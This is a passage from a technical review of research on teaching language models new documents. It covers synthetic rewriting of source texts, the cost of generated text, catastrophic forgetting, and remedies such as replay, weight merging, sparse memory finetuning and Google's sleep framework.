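GPT-4 Turbo is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, which was trained on its text. Llama's final closed-book score was higher than GPT-4's 51.3%, so it must have learned more than what GPT-4 remembered about the articles. But GPT-4 had the articles in its prompt while it was writing, and the text may reflect some of its skill at interpreting them.

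To test whether the gain depends on a stronger generator, Yang replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the student. After training on 334 million tokens, the student still scored above 51.3%, so most of the gain doesn't require a stronger generator. The scores were lower than with GPT-4's text, but they rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of tokens.

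Other experiments changed the generator and kept the method and the amount of text the same.

| Test | Method | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | SPA | 52.3% (gpt-oss-120b) | 55.5% (GPT-4o) |
| QuALITY | Questions and answers | 47.5% (gpt-oss-120b) | 53.0% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| SimpleWikiQA | Active Reading | 66.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.3% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The difference may again come from the questions. A small model can restate an obscure fact from Wikipedia as well as a large one, but a stronger model will draw more useful conclusions from a short story. If rewriting works by writing inferences out in advance, a stronger generator should help most when the questions depend on those inferences. Another possible reason for the SimpleWikiQA result, which Lin and colleagues suggest, is that a model may learn best from text close to its own level.

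*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that, on QuALITY, replacing an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one raised scores by an average of 4.5% for methods that generate documents, but by only 0.1% for questions and answers. By contrast, the table shows a gain of more than five points for questions and answers on the same test, although with different generators and less text.

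### The cost of each source token

The amount of generated text per source token varies widely. The Coursera row comes from Yang's thesis and covers 15 lecture transcripts on technical subjects.

| Source | Method | Source tokens | Generated tokens | Generated per source token | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD passages | SPA | About 30,000 | 120 million | 4,000 | 31.3% → 91.3% |
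| QuALITY articles and books | EntiGraph | 1.3 million | 455 million | 350 | 39.5% → 56.2% |
| Coursera lectures | EntiGraph | 124,000 | 32 million | 260 | 48.3% → 53.9% |

Most of the gain on SQuAD came early. SPA reached 87.7% with 22 million tokens, and the other 98 million added less than four points. *Synthetic Mixed Training* found that existing methods levelled off on QuALITY in runs of up to 700 million tokens, even with the stronger generator. Yang saw no levelling off at 334 million tokens, but the simplified model predicts it will happen once the text has covered most of the relations that follow from the source.

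Generating text can also cost more than its token count suggests, because the generator has to read the document for every request. Questions and answers are short, so most of the money goes on reading. Yang and colleagues spent over $5,000 generating 28 million tokens of questions and answers. Training on this text raised accuracy on QuALITY steeply, but they estimate that EntiGraph reaches a similar score for less money.

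Training on the EntiGraph text took about 41 hours on eight H100 processors. The model processed 910 million tokens in its two passes, 700 times the length of the source. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so training took as much computation as reading every article about 2,100 times, not counting the computation used to generate the text. Rewriting on this scale can therefore save computation only for documents that people ask about thousands of times, or even more often if a search program can find a short passage to read instead of the whole article.

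## What does training on documents damage, and does rehearsal prevent it?

Training a model on a document changes weights that the model also uses for other things, so it can lose some of what it knew or could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

The usual remedy is rehearsal, which can mean two things. Content rehearsal repeats the new material in varied forms so that the model learns it, as with self-written questions and EntiGraph's rewriting. Replay mixes older or general text into the training so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. Training can include plenty of one without the other, which is why Yang and colleagues added general text to EntiGraph's output.

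### New facts and forgotten old ones

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learning new facts makes a model give wrong answers about other facts. The experiments used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

They first sorted the questions by what the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

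The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned few of the unknown facts. Leaving them out of the training data hardly changed accuracy at that point, but they did harm with longer training. The table shows accuracy at the peak and after 50 passes, when the model had learned everything in its training set.

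| Training questions | Well-known facts, at peak | Well-known facts, 50 passes | All test questions, at peak | All test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts only | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Natural mix | 98.0% | 95.5% | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Unknown facts only | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

A straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

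K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known facts and half is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half and 36.4% when it has fitted both.

Stopping early therefore avoids the damage, but it doesn't help if the goal is for the model to learn a document, because the unknown facts are the ones it is supposed to learn. The experiment measured wrong answers to questions the model could previously answer, which is narrower than a general tendency to make things up.

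### Why similar names interfere

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

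Learning new facts damaged a model's knowledge of real places much more when the new names resembled real ones. The researchers taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while training on the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. This is evidence against two possible explanations of the damage: that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess, and that the model runs out of capacity. Either should have caused similar harm with both kinds of name.

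The researchers' explanation is that similar names share weights. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, training changes the weights so that its internal state for "Bergadena" leads to "Greece". Its state for "Milan" is similar, so the same change also pushes Milan towards Greece:

push on Milan = size of the update × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

If this is right, partly realistic names should do an intermediate amount of harm. The researchers made two sets of such names by replacing one or two tokens of each realistic name with pieces of identifiers. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixed sets, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. The names' similarity to real cities, measured before fine-tuning, increased in the same order. Training on a document about people with ordinary names might therefore do more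 damage than training on a list of serial numbers, though the experiment used isolated facts rather than documents.

The harm may also extend beyond similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage by using an earlier copy of the model as a teacher. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, saved a copy, and then trained on everything with a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities. Unlike the teacher in prompt distillation, this copy has no access to the new text, so it only holds the model close to its earlier behaviour. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Methods that limit changes to the weights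 themselves, including LoRA, worked much less well.

These experiments tested old facts with questions outside the training set, but tested new facts with the same questions the model had trained on. So they are good evidence about retention, but show little about whether the model could use the new facts in other ways.

### Nine new tokens to one general token

Replay gives the model a direct reason to keep its earlier abilities. Suppose a collection has 900,000 tokens and the model trains on it for ten passes, or 9 million tokens. A nine-to-one mix adds a million tokens of general text, which makes the training about 11% longer. On average, the model now minimises

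loss = 0.9 × loss on the documents + 0.1 × loss on general text

Two changes to the weights might each lower the document loss by 0.01, while one raises the general loss by 0.20 and the other raises it by 0.02. Without replay, training does not favour either change. If replay makes up 10% of the mixed loss, the first change raises that loss by 0.011 and the second lowers it by 0.007. Training can therefore still store the document, but it favours changes that do less damage elsewhere.

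The share of general text can be surprisingly small. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, including emails, computer code and scientific papers. They replaced up to 5% of the training mix with pretraining data and measured forgetting by the rise in loss on general text. They concluded that 1% was enough to prevent it. Their results fit this formula:

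rise in general loss = A × Dᵝ / ((1 + B × p) × N)ᵅ + E

D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pretraining data. The other values depend on the kind of text. Forgetting is worse with more new text and in smaller models, and replay reduces it in the same way as making the model larger. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay is equivalent to 6.4 times as many parameters. The first term falls by 75% with 1% replay and by 92% with 5%. For Wikipedia, the reductions are 51% and 76%.

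It is a little too strong to say that replay prevents the damage, since it doesn't affect E, which is about 0.05 for most kinds of text. A more serious problem is that the 1% figure may not hold for the longer training that a model usually needs to learn documents. Bethune and colleagues took their measurements at the point where each model best predicted unseen text of the same kind, and the general loss kept rising after that. Jiang and colleagues found that closed-book answers keep improving until the model has almost memorised the documents, which usually takes much longer. Bethune and colleagues also didn't test the models with questions about the new text.

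### Replay in document training

*On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, includes an experiment with internal company documents. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, as copied in Yiran's online notes. The second test measures whether the model follows instructions about its answers, such as length limits.

| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
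|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Mix with 70% documents | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The remaining 30% of the mix was apparently general chat data. Including it restored 34 of the 40 points lost on instructions, but the model lost 7 of the 25 points it had gained on the documents. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that the teacher in the last row was the model from before the document training. Distilling from it recovered most of the remaining loss on instructions. The score on the documents also rose by five points, although the teacher had never trained on them. The model may have already stored some of the facts in the documents but become worse at answering questions.

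Kou and colleagues found replay less effective when they trained four small models on about 14,000 questions and answers drawn from a document collection. In one version, they replaced a quarter of these with general instructions. The general score below averages three tests, covering instructions, multiple-choice knowledge questions and ordinary requests. The document questions were new to the models, which had to answer them without the text.

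| Model | Document questions, no replay | Document questions, replay | General score, original | General score, no replay | General score, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.5% | 30.8% | 60.8% | 29.0% | 41.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 24.4% | 24.7% | 66.7% | 43.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 42.8% | 75.9% | 37.0% | 57.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.1% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 23.7% | 38.4% |

Replay recovered between 38% and 51% of the lost general score in three models and none of it in Phi. Although replay left every model with a quarter fewer document questions to train on, only Llama did clearly worse on such questions.

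Some of the damage may be less serious than it looks. Qwen3-4B's score on the multiple-choice test fell from 65.8% to 8.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The test required a single letter and allowed only ten tokens, while the training answers were whole paragraphs. The model had probably stopped answering in the required form, and may still have known many of the answers. Replaying general instructions gives a model practice with other forms of answer, so it could raise this score without restoring any lost knowledge.

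### Merging with the original model

The main method that Kou and colleagues tested (Inject, Align, Recover) repairs the damage after training instead of preventing it. Inject trains the model to reconstruct the documents, Align then trains it on questions about them, and Recover merges the resulting weights with those of the original model.

The simplest merge moves every weight part of the way back:

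merged weight = original weight + λ × (trained weight − original weight)

With λ at 0.7, the merged model keeps 70% of every change. Another kind of merge keeps only the largest changes. The researchers tried 12 merges for each model and used a separate set of questions to choose one, mainly for its accuracy on the documents. The table gives results for three larger Qwen3 models, with the same general score as before.

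| Version | 8B, documents | 8B, general | 14B, documents | 14B, general | 32B, documents | 32B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.5% | 78.5% | 40.4% | 81.3% | 47.2% | 82.3% |
| Trained on questions only | 48.7% | 41.0% | 54.8% | 58.1% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Inject and Align | 57.5% | 39.2% | 60.5% | 45.3% | 63.9% | 53.5% |
| After merging | 56.8% | 54.1% | 59.6% | 69.4% | 62.8% | 71.3% |

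Merging lowered performance on the documents by about one percentage point and restored 15 to 24 points of general ability, so many of the weight changes were evidently doing more harm than good. But the merged models were still 11 to 24 points below the originals in general ability.

Pruning, a stricter method, keeps only a tenth of the weight changes and undoes the rest. It can avoid the loss of general ability if a smaller gain on the documents is acceptable. The original Qwen3-4B scored 34.3% on the documents and 75.9% on the general tests. The merged version scored 50.5% and 47.4%, while the version pruned after Inject and Align scored 44.1% and 77.7%. Pruning therefore kept about 60% of the merged version's gain on the documents with no loss of general ability. For Llama, it kept only about 44% of the gain.

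All these document scores come from new questions, so they measure more than recitation or retention. Partly correct answers count as correct, and each score comes from a single training run.

### Updating a few memory slots

Replay takes more compute as a model has more to remember. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) avoids replay by changing very few weights. The researchers replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model reads 128 of these slots for every token.

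Some slots help with almost any text, such as those that store grammar, so changing them would do widespread damage. The method looks for slots that the new text uses heavily and general text rarely uses:

score = share of the new batch's reads × log((G + 1) / (g + 1))

G is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and g is the number of those batches in which the model used the slot. In a sample of 1,000 batches, the logarithm is 0.11 for a slot used in 900 batches and 5.30 for a slot used in only 4. If the model uses both slots equally often on the new text, the rarely used slot scores 50 times as high. In the main experiment, training updated only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step and froze everything else.

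The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, as statements with many paraphrases. They then asked the original trivia questions, which tested extraction as well as retention. They measured forgetting by the F1 score on Natural Questions. It fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, although the model learned about the same amount with each.

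The percentages sound more dramatic than the underlying scores because the ordinary model started at only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions. The comparison also used different optimisers (the programs that turn the loss into weight changes) for the two methods, but this doesn't explain the result. When ordinary fine-tuning used the sparse method's optimiser, the model learned somewhat less and its Natural Questions score still fell to 0.01.

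A second experiment was closer to learning real documents. The model trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages rewritten with Active Reading, then answered 100 questions about them. The sparse method did as well as the others on these questions and forgot much less. Lin and colleagues didn't report separate results for reversed or multi-hop questions.

Their model was pretrained with a memory layer, which most existing models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models. It reports fast learning with little forgetting on two sets of factual questions, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning the model learned little and became much worse at school maths problems.

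### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026), based on the paper *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), presents a way for models to keep learning new facts with less forgetting. The model alternates between a waking phase, when it reads new material, and a sleep phase, when it reads nothing new and trains on text it generates itself.

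Some blocks of the model's weights change often and others rarely. Before an update overwrites what a fast block has stored, the sleep phase copies it to a slower block. This step, called consolidation, adds small matrices to the slower block and trains only those, so that the model behaves the same after the update as before. Consolidation has the same purpose as replay, but uses the model's own output instead of stored data.

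The next step, called dreaming, builds on SEAL and rehearses content using notes that the model writes itself. The researchers tested the whole system closed-book on SEAL's SQuAD questions.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuned without generated notes | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |

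Dreaming accounts for 13 of the 17 points gained on single passages and 10 of the 14 gained on 200 passages. Sleep beats SEAL by two or three points, but it scores far below the 91.3% that SPA reached on the same 200 passages with much more generated text.

In one test of forgetting, a model learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from its pretraining data. When it learned the languages one after the other using only its prompt, the model lost most of its improvement. With three stages of consolidation, it did almost as well as when it learned each language alone. The consolidation framework also did better than several other methods at learning new categories of text over time.

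Behrouz and colleagues tested new knowledge with questions about documents, and retention with translation and classification. They didn't report how much general knowledge the model lost while learning the SQuAD passages, which is what someone training a model on documents would most need to know.
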